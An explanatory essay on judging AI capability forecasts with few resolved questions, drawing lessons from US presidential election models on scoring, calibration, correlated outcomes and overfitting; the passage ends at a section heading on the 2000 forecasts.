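# How to validate AI forecasting methods when few questions have resolved: lessons from US presidential election models

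## What do election forecasters and AI forecasters predict, and what does it mean to validate a method?

Election forecasters predict the result of a vote, usually with a statistical model. Political scientists have published such forecasts for US presidential elections since the early 1980s, often months ahead, and news organizations have since built models that they update daily. AI forecasting is newer. AI forecasters predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and when, such as how well the best model will score on a certain test next December, or in which year AI systems could take over the work of the researchers who build them.

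Validating a forecasting method means collecting evidence that its next forecasts will be about as accurate as its makers expect. The natural evidence is a long record of past forecasts compared with outcomes, but neither election forecasting nor AI forecasting has one. Most of the election models start in 1948, and the United States held only twenty presidential elections from then through 2024. The AI milestones that matter most have not happened yet.

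### Election models

A fundamentals model predicts the vote from conditions such as economic growth, the president's approval rating and the time the president's party has spent in office. It uses no polls about the candidates. Tien and Lewis-Beck (2024), in *The Political Economy Model*, estimated a simple one from the nineteen elections between 1948 and 2020:

Vote = 37.60 + 0.28 × Popularity + 0.78 × Growth

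Vote is the percentage that the candidate of the president's party receives, counting only Democratic and Republican votes. Popularity is the percentage of Americans who approve of the president in Gallup's July poll. Growth is the percentage change in gross national product over the first half of the election year. The three numbers in the equation minimize the sum of the squared errors over those nineteen elections. Ten more points of approval go with 2.8 more points of the vote.

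In July 2024, Joe Biden's approval rating was 36 percent, and the economy had grown by 0.48 percent since the start of the year. From these figures, the equation predicted about 48.1 percent for Kamala Harris, his party's candidate. She received 49.19 percent, according to East Carolina University's page *Dr. Lockerbie’s 2024 Presidential Election Forecast*.

The fundamentals model in *Time for Change Model Predicts Close Election* (Abramowitz, 2024) adds the number of terms the president's party has held the White House, because since the Second World War that party has won 7 of 9 elections after a single term and only 2 of 10 after two or more. For 2024 the model gave Harris a lead of 2.6 points, so two reasonable equations, estimated from almost the same elections, pointed to different winners.

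A poll-based model starts from an average of many opinion polls, which describes opinion on the days of polling. To turn that average into a forecast, the modeler has to account for the chance that voters will change their minds by November and the chance that the polls all lean the same way. The polls could still share a lean on the eve of the vote. 538 (2024), a forecasting site then owned by ABC News, reported in *How 538 is adjusting our election model for Harris versus Trump* that state polls had missed the final margin by 4 points on average in the previous two presidential elections.

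Many of the best-known public forecasts combine polls and fundamentals. In August 2024, 538 ran a polls forecast and a fundamentals forecast separately, drew 10,000 simulated elections from each, and mixed them in proportions that depended on the date. Polls supplied 81 percent of the mix 69 days before the election and were to supply 98.5 percent on election day. This method had just replaced a single large model that determined the weights itself. On July 21, Donald Trump led the Pennsylvania polls by 3.9 points, while the fundamentals had Joe Biden ahead by 1. Weighting each by its certainty would have put Trump ahead by 2.6 points, but the large model put him ahead by 0.3 because of how it linked Pennsylvania to every other state.

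### AI forecasts

The simplest AI forecasts extend a trend line. Many of them use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model should succeed half the time. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes raising that figure to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, with a 20th percentile of roughly 15 hours and an 80th percentile of roughly 40. By March the forecast already looked too low to Cotra.

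A structural timeline model divides AI progress into parts, such as computing power, human research labor and the speedup that AI gives to that labor. Its builders specify how each part affects the others, then run the model many times to produce a probability distribution over the dates when AI might reach a milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, maintains one whose main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

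The group's August 2026 update includes a version simple enough to check by hand. It assumes that the speedup AI gives to programmers, minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated a present speedup of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a speedup of 20x at the milestone. The speedup minus one must then grow from 1 to 19. That takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which would put the milestone around May 2028.

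Structural models can disagree by years. The full AI Futures model has 33 parameters, while METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight to reach the date in its title. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

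The remaining forecasts rest on judgment. Surveys ask many AI experts a question, while tournaments ask skilled forecasters and score them as the questions resolve. On a much smaller scale, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) asked three professional forecasters when AI would be better than the best engineers at coding for AI research, and far faster and at lower cost. Their combined median was 2033, with an 80 percent range from 2027 to beyond 2050.

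These questions resolve on very different schedules. Cotra's is due to resolve at the end of the year in which it was asked, like most questions about benchmark scores or company revenue. Even then, the answer may be uncertain, because METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and Cotra's median is well above that. Timeline forecasts are much harder to settle. If no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, the November forecast will look worse, but a distribution that stretches past 2050 could take decades to refute.

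The wording of AI forecasts also makes them harder to check. An election has a date fixed by law and an official count, whereas the definition of an automated coder depends on which of two things a company would rather give up, a choice that companies may never face. The AI Futures Project also decided in August 2026 that its forecasts would assume AI is developed as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI down, that assumption will be false, and the forecasts may never be properly tested.

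### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score for a predicted number is the absolute error, which is the size of the gap between the forecast and the result. A common score for a stated probability is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

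The table uses three elections as examples. Tien and Lewis-Beck published each vote forecast before the election. The probabilities are invented, for an imaginary forecaster predicting whether the president's party would win the popular vote.

| Election | Forecast vote (%) | Actual vote (%) | Absolute error | Invented probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 51.0 | 51.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
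| 2020 | 43.3 | 47.7 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2024 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 1.9 | | | 0.10 |

Someone who answers 50 percent to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.10 looks respectable.

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, events given a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time, and so on. The imaginary forecaster used three different probabilities once each, which is too few forecasts to check calibration. 538 had enough forecasts to check when it applied its revised model, state by state, to the elections of 2000 to 2020. Candidates given a 70 percent chance won about 74 percent of the time, and events given a 30 percent chance happened 22 percent of the time.

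A well-calibrated forecast isn't necessarily useful. If the president's party wins half of all elections, a forecaster who always answers 50 percent is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25. A low Brier score can also be misleading. The 538 model scored 0.033 on those past elections, but that average includes many states, such as California and Wyoming, where the winner was never in doubt.

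### Three ways to test a method

The weakest test is fit to past data, which scores a model on the same cases from which its coefficients were estimated. On this test, Tien and Lewis-Beck's equation has a typical miss of 2.76 points and accounts for 75 percent of the variation in the vote. These figures make the equation look somewhat more accurate than it is, because its coefficients were chosen to make these misses small.

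A pseudo-out-of-sample test fits a model to part of the past data and scores its predictions of the rest. Tien and Lewis-Beck left out one election at a time, re-estimated their equation from the other eighteen and predicted the one they had left out. The equation predicted the popular-vote winner correctly in 16 of 19 cases. Counting winners is a crude measure, because the prediction for 2000 was off by 6.5 points and counts as a success, while the one for 1960 was off by only 2.3 and counts as a failure. The test is "pseudo" because the people who run it already know the results. Tien and Lewis-Beck had seen all nineteen when they chose this version of the equation and decided how to treat the unusual years.

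Only a true out-of-sample test removes that knowledge, because it scores forecasts published before the outcome. The vote forecasts in the table above were tested this way, and the one for 2020 can be compared with the equation's result when that election is held out. With 2020 held out, the equation gives the president's party 45.3 percent, a miss of 2.4 points. The forecast published in 2020 missed by 4.4 points. Both should use only elections through 2016, so the difference presumably comes from later changes to the data or the equation.

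Similarly, the design that 538 dropped in 2024 produced the expected results on past elections, and its odd behavior became apparent only when the site ran it on a live race. The site also conceded that hindsight helps any model in tests on past events.

Researchers have also begun to test AI forecasts against later events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared a detailed scenario from April 2025 with what happened and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent as more data came in, so even a forecast made in advance can have a score that changes after it is first graded.

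### From one forecast to the method behind it

Validating a forecasting method means finding out how it performs over many uses, because a single forecast can be right by luck or wrong even though the method is sound. The political economy equation missed by a tenth of a point in 2016 and by 4.4 points in 2020. Neither result should have changed many minds about the equation, because its typical miss is nearly 3 points and it will produce both small and large misses sooner or later.

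It can be hard to say what method an AI timeline forecast uses. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, three months after the group published its model. If the milestone arrives in 2028, the later forecast will look good and the earlier one poor, even though much the same method produced both. The forecasters also adjust the model's output. An earlier version of the model gave Eli Lifland a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone, but Lifland published 2030 to allow for unknown errors and [now thinks](#) 2030 was closer to the truth.

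One reason it is hard to judge methods by their records in both fields is that few outcomes are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help you guess the others. State results in a presidential election are far from independent. In the model that 538 retired, a candidate who gained a point on the fundamentals in one state would gain about 0.8 points in the others on average. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) therefore warn in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that state results from ten national elections are not 500 separate data points. Scores on different AI benchmarks aren't independent either, since one strong new model can raise many of them in the same week.

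The other difficulty is that conditions change between outcomes. A regime is a period in which the predictors relate to the outcome in roughly the same way, and a record from one regime may be a poor guide to the next. Modelers had to decide how to treat the pandemic election of 2020. Abramowitz left the year out, arguing that voters would not blame a president for that slump as they would for an ordinary one. Tien and Lewis-Beck kept it but replaced the recorded fall in output, 5.4 percent, with 4.14 percent.

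Slower changes are harder to spot. *My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024) recounts a dispute in which Silver, the founder of 538, objected that the site's new model gave Biden too much credit for being the incumbent, because that advantage had shrunk as the electorate polarized. This dispute is hard to settle with data from twenty elections, since only the last few took place in the polarized era.

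AI itself may be changing the relation between effort and progress in AI. The AI Futures Project used to assume that progress was as fast as it would have been with human researchers alone, but dropped the assumption in August 2026 as increasingly false. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by that date was below 4 percent under even the most aggressive of their model's distributions. The model may have been wrong from the start, or it may have described conditions that were ending, and a single surprise is compatible with either explanation.

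## How many outcomes does it take to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one?

A long enough record would show whether a bad miss came from a bad method or bad luck. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) found that, for presidential elections, building such a record would take decades for the easiest comparisons and thousands of years for the hardest.

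### Beating a coin flip

Their simplest comparison pits a forecaster against a pundit who picks each winner by flipping a coin. Suppose the forecaster names the right winner 75 percent of the time, as 538 did over the four elections from 2008 to 2020. After one election, the forecaster is ahead only if the forecaster was right and the pundit was wrong, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5 percent. The pundit is ahead with a probability of 12.5 percent, and they are tied with a probability of 50 percent.

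The same calculation can be done for longer records with the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of correct calls. The table shows how many elections it takes for the forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead.

| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
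| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The number of elections needed rises steeply as a forecaster's edge shrinks, because the effect of luck on a record falls only with the square root of the record's length. A forecaster who is right 55 percent of the time has a 5-point edge over a coin flip, a fifth of the 25-point edge of one who is right 75 percent of the time, and so needs roughly 25 times as many elections to demonstrate skill.

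These figures are optimistic because Grimmer and colleagues assumed that the forecaster's skill never changes, that the pundit has none of the forecaster's information, and that election results are independent of one another. Each assumption makes an election as informative as possible. Real pundits also read the polls, so they are harder to outperform than a coin flip.

### Telling two good forecasters apart

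Most people who follow forecasts want to know which of several sensible forecasters to believe, and finding out takes much longer. Grimmer and colleagues imagined that the favorite in every election has a true 89 percent chance of winning, the chance that 538's final forecast gave Joe Biden in 2020. One forecaster always says 89 percent, and so is perfectly calibrated, while a rival always says 85 percent. The perfect forecaster would need 647 elections, or 2,588 years, to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better Brier score.

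The rival has the better score whenever the favorite has won fewer than 87 percent of the elections so far, because 87 is halfway between the two forecasts of 85 and 89 percent. If the true rate is 89 percent, the observed rate will often be below 87 percent by chance until the record is hundreds of elections long. Against a rival who always says 50 percent, the halfway point is 69.5 percent, and seven elections are enough to tell the two forecasters apart.

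The same problem arises outside elections. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) considered a forecaster whose probabilities are 10 points off on questions where the true probability is 50 percent. Over 100 questions, this forecaster still has a 16 percent chance of beating one who gives the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to 2 percent.

Nobody knows the true probabilities in practice, but MacKay also derived a limit on how much luck can affect a comparison between two real forecasters. If their probabilities typically differ by δ, then over N independent questions the gap between their average Brier scores has a standard deviation (the typical size of its random variation) of at most δ/√N. For forecasters who typically differ by 0.1, that is at most 0.01 over 100 questions, so a gap of more than about 0.02 would be hard to attribute to luck. MacKay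 won a departmental tournament on the 2010 World Cup by 0.002, beating a head of department who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and concluded that the win was probably luck.

Good forecasters may differ by very little. *Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with the consensus of prediction markets. In its simulations, the differences from the market were between 0.003 and 0.008. An 80 percent chance of detecting differences that small would require about 2,200 to 15,500 predictions.

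Each presidential election also provides state results. To see how much these help, Grimmer and colleagues simulated a world in which 538's 2020 model was exactly right. They drew 40,000 sequences of 1,000 elections from it and compared 538's forecast with four others. The table shows how many elections it would take to reliably distinguish 538's forecast from the others.

| Rival forecast | State Brier score | State winners called | Electoral votes, squared error | Electoral votes, absolute error |
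|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cycle | 17 | 55 | 529 | 653 |
| The Economist | 21 | 317 | 302 | over 1,000 |
| PredictIt (a betting exchange) | 22 | 23 | 33 | 44 |
| 538's forecast from 2016 | 14 | 27 | 29 | 39 |

Even with the most sensitive measure, the state Brier score, it would take 14 elections, or 56 years, to reject a forecast that was four years out of date and made for different candidates. A forecaster who does better on the average state can also still do worse on the national result, which depends on a few large swing states.

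This simulation also makes forecasters easier to rank than they would be in practice. It repeats the same election every four years, with the same polls and the same economy, and each forecaster repeats the same forecast. If conditions changed so that different forecasters did best at different times, it would take longer to rank them.

The real record is inconclusive, as we would expect from the simulation. From 2008 to 2020, the average fundamentals forecast missed the two-party vote by 1.0 points, and the final poll-based forecasts by 0.9. The poll-based forecasts were more accurate in the first two elections, but in the last two they missed by 1.2 points, compared with only 0.3 for the fundamentals average.

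A draw is surprising, because the poll-based forecasts could use polls from the day before the election, while the fundamentals forecasts came out weeks or months earlier. But the comparison favors the fundamentals forecasts, because their figure for each year is an average of 10 to 16 forecasts, whose errors partly cancel, while the poll-based figures are for individual forecasters.

### Why fifty states are not fifty tests

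State results add so little information because forecasters tend to get them right or wrong together. If the polls miss a certain kind of voter, they miss that voter in both Wisconsin and Michigan.

Suppose a forecaster calls the winner in N states in each of T elections, and we measure accuracy as the share of correct calls. Let σ² be the variance of a single call, and let ρ be the correlation between calls in two different states in the same election. If ρ is 0, an error in one state is no clue to errors elsewhere. If ρ is 1, the forecaster gets every state right or every state wrong. Grimmer and colleagues assume that ρ is the same for every pair of states and that separate elections are independent. The variance of the measured accuracy is then

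σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

More states make the first term smaller. The second term doesn't contain N, so only more elections can reduce it.

For a single election, T is 1, and the two terms add up to σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. If the calls were independent, n of them would give a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent calls that would be as informative as the N correlated ones:

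n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 50 states and a correlation of 0.1 between states, the effective sample size is 8.5. At 0.3 it is 3.2, and at 0.5 it is 2. It can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, however many states there are. At a correlation of 0.3, the 500 state calls from ten elections would count as about 32 independent calls.

The formula gives forecasters too much credit because it assumes that every state is equally hard to call, when most are safe for one party. Counting counties or precincts instead of states wouldn't help much, because forecast errors are even more alike across neighboring counties than across states.

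The same formula applies to forecasts about AI. Suppose a forecaster answers 40 yes-or-no questions about benchmark scores that all resolve in the same year, and the correlation is 0.3, a value invented for this example. The effective sample size is 40/(1 + 39 × 0.3), or 40/12.7, which is about 3.

Forty questions about the same year are worth 3.1 independent ones, and another 360 would raise that only to 3.3. Spreading the original 40 over five years would raise it to about 13, provided that the years were independent of one another, because each year's eight questions would be worth 2.6 independent ones.

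Small samples are especially bad for checking calibration. Gelman and colleagues give the example of ten independent events, each forecast at 70 percent. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the true rate and the observed one, is √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or about 14 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily see anywhere from five to nine of the events happen. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 84 events. If the 40 benchmark questions were all forecast at 70 percent, the standard error would be 7 points with independent outcomes, but 26 points if each pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.3.

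A large number of forecasts can hide this problem. Gelman and colleagues discuss a calibration graph that 538 published in 2019, based on hundreds of thousands of predictions. The graph counted each race once for every day the site had a forecast for it, and all the races came from a few election years.

Correlation between questions also affects which forecaster scores highest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers someone predicting, in September 2024, what the US government will do in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster accounts for both possible winners in every prediction. Someone who assumes one winner will score very well if that guess is right, so when many forecasters compete, the top scorer is likely to be an overconfident one who got lucky.

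A forecaster who assumes that AI progress will be fast could also look skilled on dozens of questions after one fast year because of a single correct guess. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends testing over several separate periods, with new forecasts made for each, because a forecaster who relies on such guesses is unlikely to be right every time.

### Scoring the margin instead of the winner

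Andrew Gelman, a statistician who was working on The Economist's election forecast, replied to the paper by Grimmer and colleagues in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). He agreed that there were too few elections but thought "decades to millennia" was an overstatement. The coin-flip comparison counts only winners, so it leaves out most of what a forecaster predicted.

For example, Ronald Reagan won the 1984 election by 18 points, with about 59 percent of the two-party vote. Forecasts of 58 percent and 51 percent would both have been right about the winner, but the first would have missed his share by 1 point and the second by 8. In a near-tie like the 2000 election, forecasts of 50.5 and 49.5 percent for the same candidate are almost equally good, but only one is right about who won the popular vote.

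Gelman and colleagues had made this argument in 2020 against the "Keys to the White House", probably the best-known method that predicts only winners. Allan Lichtman, a historian at American University, developed it in 1981 with the mathematician Vladimir Keilis-Borok. It consists of 13 true-or-false statements, such as that the economy is not in recession and that the candidate of the president's party is charismatic. If six or more are false, the method predicts that the president's party will lose, and the prediction is the same whether six are false or ten.

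The number of correct predictions in Lichtman's famous record depends on whether the Keys predict the popular vote or the presidency. In 2000 they pointed to Al Gore, who won the popular vote but lost the presidency. Lichtman counted this as a success because the Keys predict the popular vote, as stated in the 1990 and 1996 editions of Lichtman's book. In 2016 they pointed to Donald Trump, who won the presidency but lost the popular vote by 2.1 points, and Lichtman counted that as a success too.

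In History News Network's *Assuming History's a Good Guide, Trump's Going to Win*, published before the 2016 election, Lichtman predicted a Trump presidency and wrote in the next paragraph that "the Keys predict the national popular vote". His article in the journal *Social Education* repeated this rule in October 2016. Both articles are evidence against his current claim that the Keys had switched to predicting the winner of the presidency by the time of his final 2016 prediction.

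Lichtman says he finished the journal article before making his final prediction in an interview with the Washington Post. The Postrider, a site that publishes its own election models, reports in *Allan Lichtman Says He Changed What the 13 Keys Predicted for 2016* that the journal's editor said Lichtman submitted the article the day after that interview and reviewed the proofs on October 3. When The Postrider asked again, the editor deferred to Lichtman's account. *Historian's Prediction*, American University's announcement of the call, now carries a correction that the Keys predict the winner and not the popular vote.

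Allan Lichtman's Keys to the White House predicted that Kamala Harris would win in 2024, but she lost both the popular vote and the Electoral College. Lichtman admitted the error but did not blame the Keys, and told viewers that "you cannot change a model on the fly" after one failure (Scripps News, *Allan Lichtman analyzes where his 'keys to the White House' went wrong*). That is fair, but a short run of successes is equally weak evidence that a model works.

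If we apply either rule consistently, the Keys were right in 9 of the 11 elections from 1984 to 2024. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 3 percent of the time. The record is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 48 to 98 percent.

Some of those elections were also easy to predict. The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman is Famous for Correctly Predicting the 2016 Election* points out that Bill Clinton was 16 points ahead in the polls when Lichtman called the 1996 race. Lichtman replied that he made some calls long before the result looked safe, such as in April 1982, when he predicted Reagan's reelection while Reagan's approval rating was 43 percent. Vote-share forecasts could have settled whether the Keys were more informative than the polls, but Lichtman wrote in 2011 that the Keys were "not designed to estimate percentages".

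Scoring forecasts on the margin instead of the winner seems to give a useful but not enormous gain. *Checking assumptions*, a paper about statistics in health research, reports that cutting a continuous variable in two at its median can reduce statistical power as much as throwing away 36 percent of the data. At that rate, twenty elections scored by vote share would be as informative as about 31 scored by winner. The exact gain will depend on the models and the elections.

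Grimmer and colleagues replied to Gelman that it would take until 2028 to distinguish a coin-flipper from a forecaster who began in 1980 and was right 85 percent of the time. Gelman objected that this still counted only whether the forecaster picked the winner, and that models could already predict that the 1984 and 1996 elections would not be close. Elliott Morris, who ran 538 at the time, suggested comparing forecasters instead with a pundit who expects each state to vote roughly as it did last time. Such a pundit is harder to beat than a coin-flipper because safe states such as Wyoming would always be correct.

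Scoring the margin does little to distinguish good forecasters from one another. The simulation by Grimmer and colleagues scored electoral vote totals as well as winners, and the perfect forecast still needed at least 29 elections to be distinguishable. Gelman agrees, and thinks accuracy alone will never be enough to choose between reasonable forecasts, including The Economist's.

Very bad forecasts are easier to reject. In 2016, some models gave Hillary Clinton a 99 percent chance of winning, which left Donald Trump about 1 percent. A forecaster who gave Clinton 70 percent left Trump about 30 percent, which is 30 times as high, so his victory in that single election was strong evidence against the 99 percent models.

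### Levels and dates in AI forecasts

Forecasters can make the same change on many AI questions. They can predict what the best score on a benchmark will be in December, rather than whether it will pass 80 percent by then. Cotra's median forecast for time horizons at the end of 2026, for example, was 24 hours. If the question is whether the time horizon will exceed 40 hours, results of 16 and 38 hours both count as "no", although the first is well below the median and the second is well above it.

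Because time horizons grow exponentially, it makes more sense to score the ratio between forecast and result than the difference in hours. A result of 48 hours would be one doubling above Cotra's median. At the historical rate of a little under two doublings a year, progress would be six or seven months ahead of the forecast. Company revenue and computing power can be scored the same way.

This only works if the level can be measured reliably. In the range where METR's measurements are unreliable, an error of one doubling might come from the forecast or from the test. Benchmarks also have a ceiling. Once the best models score 97 or 98 percent, almost everyone's forecast will be close, so the result will be little help in identifying skilled forecasters, just as a landslide is little help in judging an election model that only names winners.

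Forecasts of dates are harder to judge, because a date can be scored only after the event has happened. Suppose one forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that a milestone arrives by the end of 2027, and another gives 10 percent. If it arrives by then, the first forecaster gave that outcome four times the probability the second did, and the exact month adds information about both. If it doesn't, the second forecaster gave that outcome only 1.5 times the probability the first did (90 percent against 60).

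Some questions have no useful level, such as whether a legislature will pass a law or whether a company would give up its AI rather than its engineers.

Scoring levels also doesn't remove the correlation between questions. Suppose each of the 40 benchmark questions asks whether a score will be above the forecaster's median. If the yes-or-no answers have a correlation of 0.3 and the benchmark scores follow bell curves, the scores have a correlation of about 0.45. By the formula above, the 40 scores are equivalent to only about two independent outcomes, compared with about three for the yes-or-no answers.

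Scoring a forecast of a level gives more information than scoring a yes or no, but correlation between the questions nearly cancels that advantage. Switching to levels would help about as much as having 7 percent more data for finding out whether the forecaster's medians are generally too high or too low. If the questions were independent, it would help as much as having 57 percent more data, so levels help most when the questions are spread over several years.

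## Why did election models that fitted the past so well miss new elections?

A shortage of elections makes forecasters hard to judge and good models hard to build. With only 12 or 16 past elections, a modeler can nearly always find an equation that fits them closely. Some of the fit comes from lasting habits of voters, such as punishing the president's party for a recession. The rest comes from accidents of particular years, such as a scandal or a weak candidate. Fitting these accidents is called overfitting. Because they won't recur in the same way, an overfitted equation does worse on the next election than on the old ones.

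### How a regression uses up elections

Equations like Tien and Lewis-Beck's are regressions, with a constant and one coefficient for each predictor. Adding a predictor brings the equation closer to the data, whether or not the predictor matters. An equation with one predictor can fit any two elections perfectly, because a straight line can pass through any two points, and an equation with nine predictors can fit any ten.

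After the 2016 election, Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, showed his students that a model can fit one set of elections and fail on others. As he recounts in Mind Matters' *Election Models*, he used the election-day high temperatures in nine cities to fit the popular vote in the ten elections from 1980 to 2016 perfectly. He had picked the cities, which included Broken Bow, Nebraska, because they were in small states and he liked their names. Some students began to invent theories about how the weather affects elections, but nine columns of random numbers fitted the results just as well. When Smith applied the temperature equation to the ten elections before 1980, it gave Franklin Roosevelt minus 11 percent of the vote in 1940, when he actually won 55 percent.

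Real election models have fewer predictors, which reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it. On average, k predictors that have nothing to do with the vote will account for k/(n − 1) of the variation in the vote over n elections. Four such predictors account for 27 percent of the variation over 16 elections and 36 percent over 12. Five account for 33 and 45 percent.

The table shows the effect on accuracy when the modeler has to estimate the coefficients from past elections. The calculations assume that the predictors follow bell curves and that even someone who knew the true equation would typically miss by 3 points, because part of every result is unpredictable.

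| Past elections | Predictors | Typical miss on those elections | Typical miss on a new election |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 5 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 5 | 2.1 | 4.4 |

If only two of the five predictors matter, including the other three makes the equation fit past elections more closely but predict new ones less accurately. With five predictors and 12 elections, the typical error on a new election is twice that on the 12 used to fit the equation.

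Modelers usually report a standard error that corrects for the number of coefficients in the equation but not for the equations they tried and discarded.

### How searching adds hidden freedom

Suppose a modeler tests 100 predictors against 16 elections, and none of the predictors is related to the vote. A single predictor chosen in advance would typically have a correlation with the vote of about 0.2, positive or negative, and would have only about a 1 in 70 chance of exceeding 0.6. But the best of the 100 would typically have a correlation a little above 0.6, and would seem to explain about 40 percent of the variation in the vote.

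Genuine predictors often fit past elections no better than junk predictors that got lucky. *The Referendum That Didn't Happen* (Campbell, 2001) reports a correlation of 0.60 between the vote and economic growth in the second quarter of the election year, over the 13 elections from 1948 to 1996. Growth is more trustworthy than a lucky junk predictor because political scientists had a theory about it, and evidence from other kinds of elections, before they looked at these 13.

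Smith's second experiment shows how much searching through predictors can improve a model's fit to past elections. He collected high and low temperatures for 25 cities, which gave him 50 possible predictors, and had a computer try all 2,118,760 combinations of five. Five unrelated predictors chosen in advance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.75 between the equation's output and ten election results. The set Smith found reached 0.94, but it predicted ten other elections, those from 1940 to 1976, very poorly.

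Election modelers have to make many small choices. Linzer (2014), in *The Future of Election Forecasting*, points out that political scientists agree that a good economy helps the president's party, but their theories rarely specify whether to measure it by output, income or unemployment. There are too few elections to settle the question with data. Three measures of the economy, three periods over which to average them, two starting years and two ways of treating wartime elections give 36 possible equations. The standard error reported for the published equation doesn't account for the other 35.

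Even a single predictor can involve several hidden choices. Helmut Norpoth, a political scientist at Stony Brook University, predicts presidential elections from the candidates' performance in primaries. Smith notes that Norpoth counts all the primaries for elections before 1952, only New Hampshire from 1952 to 2004, and New Hampshire plus South Carolina from 2008. In 2020 this model gave Donald Trump a 91 to 95 percent chance of reelection, but he lost.

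### Ray Fair's equation in 1992 and 1996

Ray Fair, an economist at Yale, described the best-documented case of overfitting in this field, which was in his own election model. He published the equation in 1978 to predict the vote from economic growth, inflation and incumbency, and has updated it after every election since. In *Econometrics and Presidential Elections*, Fair (1996) explains that the equation looked good until 1992. Given the actual economic figures, the 1980 version missed the 1984 result by 2.8 points, and the 1984 version missed the 1988 result by 1.7.

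Fair predicted that George H. W. Bush would win 55.7 percent of the two-party vote in 1992, but Bush won 46.5 percent. According to The American Prospect's *Forecasting Follies*, a Bush insider said that the campaign had put off aggressive tactics because it believed a model that predicted an easy win.

After the government revised its economic statistics, Fair re-estimated the equation on the same elections with the new figures. The coefficient on growth fell by more than half, and the coefficient on inflation more than doubled. He took this as a possible sign that the equation had too many coefficients for so few elections.

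Fair then looked for changes that would account for 1992. He measured growth and inflation over longer periods and dropped a time trend. He also added a count of "good news" quarters, those in which growth exceeded 2.9 percent, the threshold that fitted best. Bush's administration was the only one since 1916 without any. Fair added another predictor for how long the president's party had held the White House, using a formula he picked from five versions. He also assumed that inflation and good news had no effect in the elections of 1920, 1944 and 1948, because of the world wars.

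The new equation had a standard error of only 1.9 points and gave Bill Clinton a narrow victory in 1992, with 50.1 percent. But when Fair left 1992 out of the estimation, the equation gave Clinton 46.7 percent, a miss of 6.8 points, even though Fair had chosen the predictors with that election in mind.

Fair had some evidence for the equation. When its coefficients were estimated only from elections through 1960, it missed the next seven by an average of 1.4 points, although he already knew those results when he chose the predictors. He also warned readers that "much searching was done". He wrote that there might be something to the equation if it came within two or three points in the next two or three elections.

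Fair's revised equation failed the first of these tests, the 1996 election. Using his economic forecasts from May 1996, his preferred version predicted that Clinton would win 49.5 percent, but Clinton won 54.7 percent. The changes that had helped the equation fit 1992 made this forecast worse. The older versions, which Fair had replaced, predicted a substantial Clinton victory, largely because they still included a big advantage for a president seeking reelection.

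Since then, Fair has kept the same equation and only re-estimated it after each election, although the threshold for a strong quarter is now 3.2 percent. The equation has done very well in some years, missing by half a point in 2000 and by 0.2 points in 2024. But its standard error is now about 3 points, up from 1.9 just after the 1992 revision. We would expect a rise like this if part of the original fit came from searching, because the later elections did not influence the choice of predictors.

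### The seven forecasts of 2000

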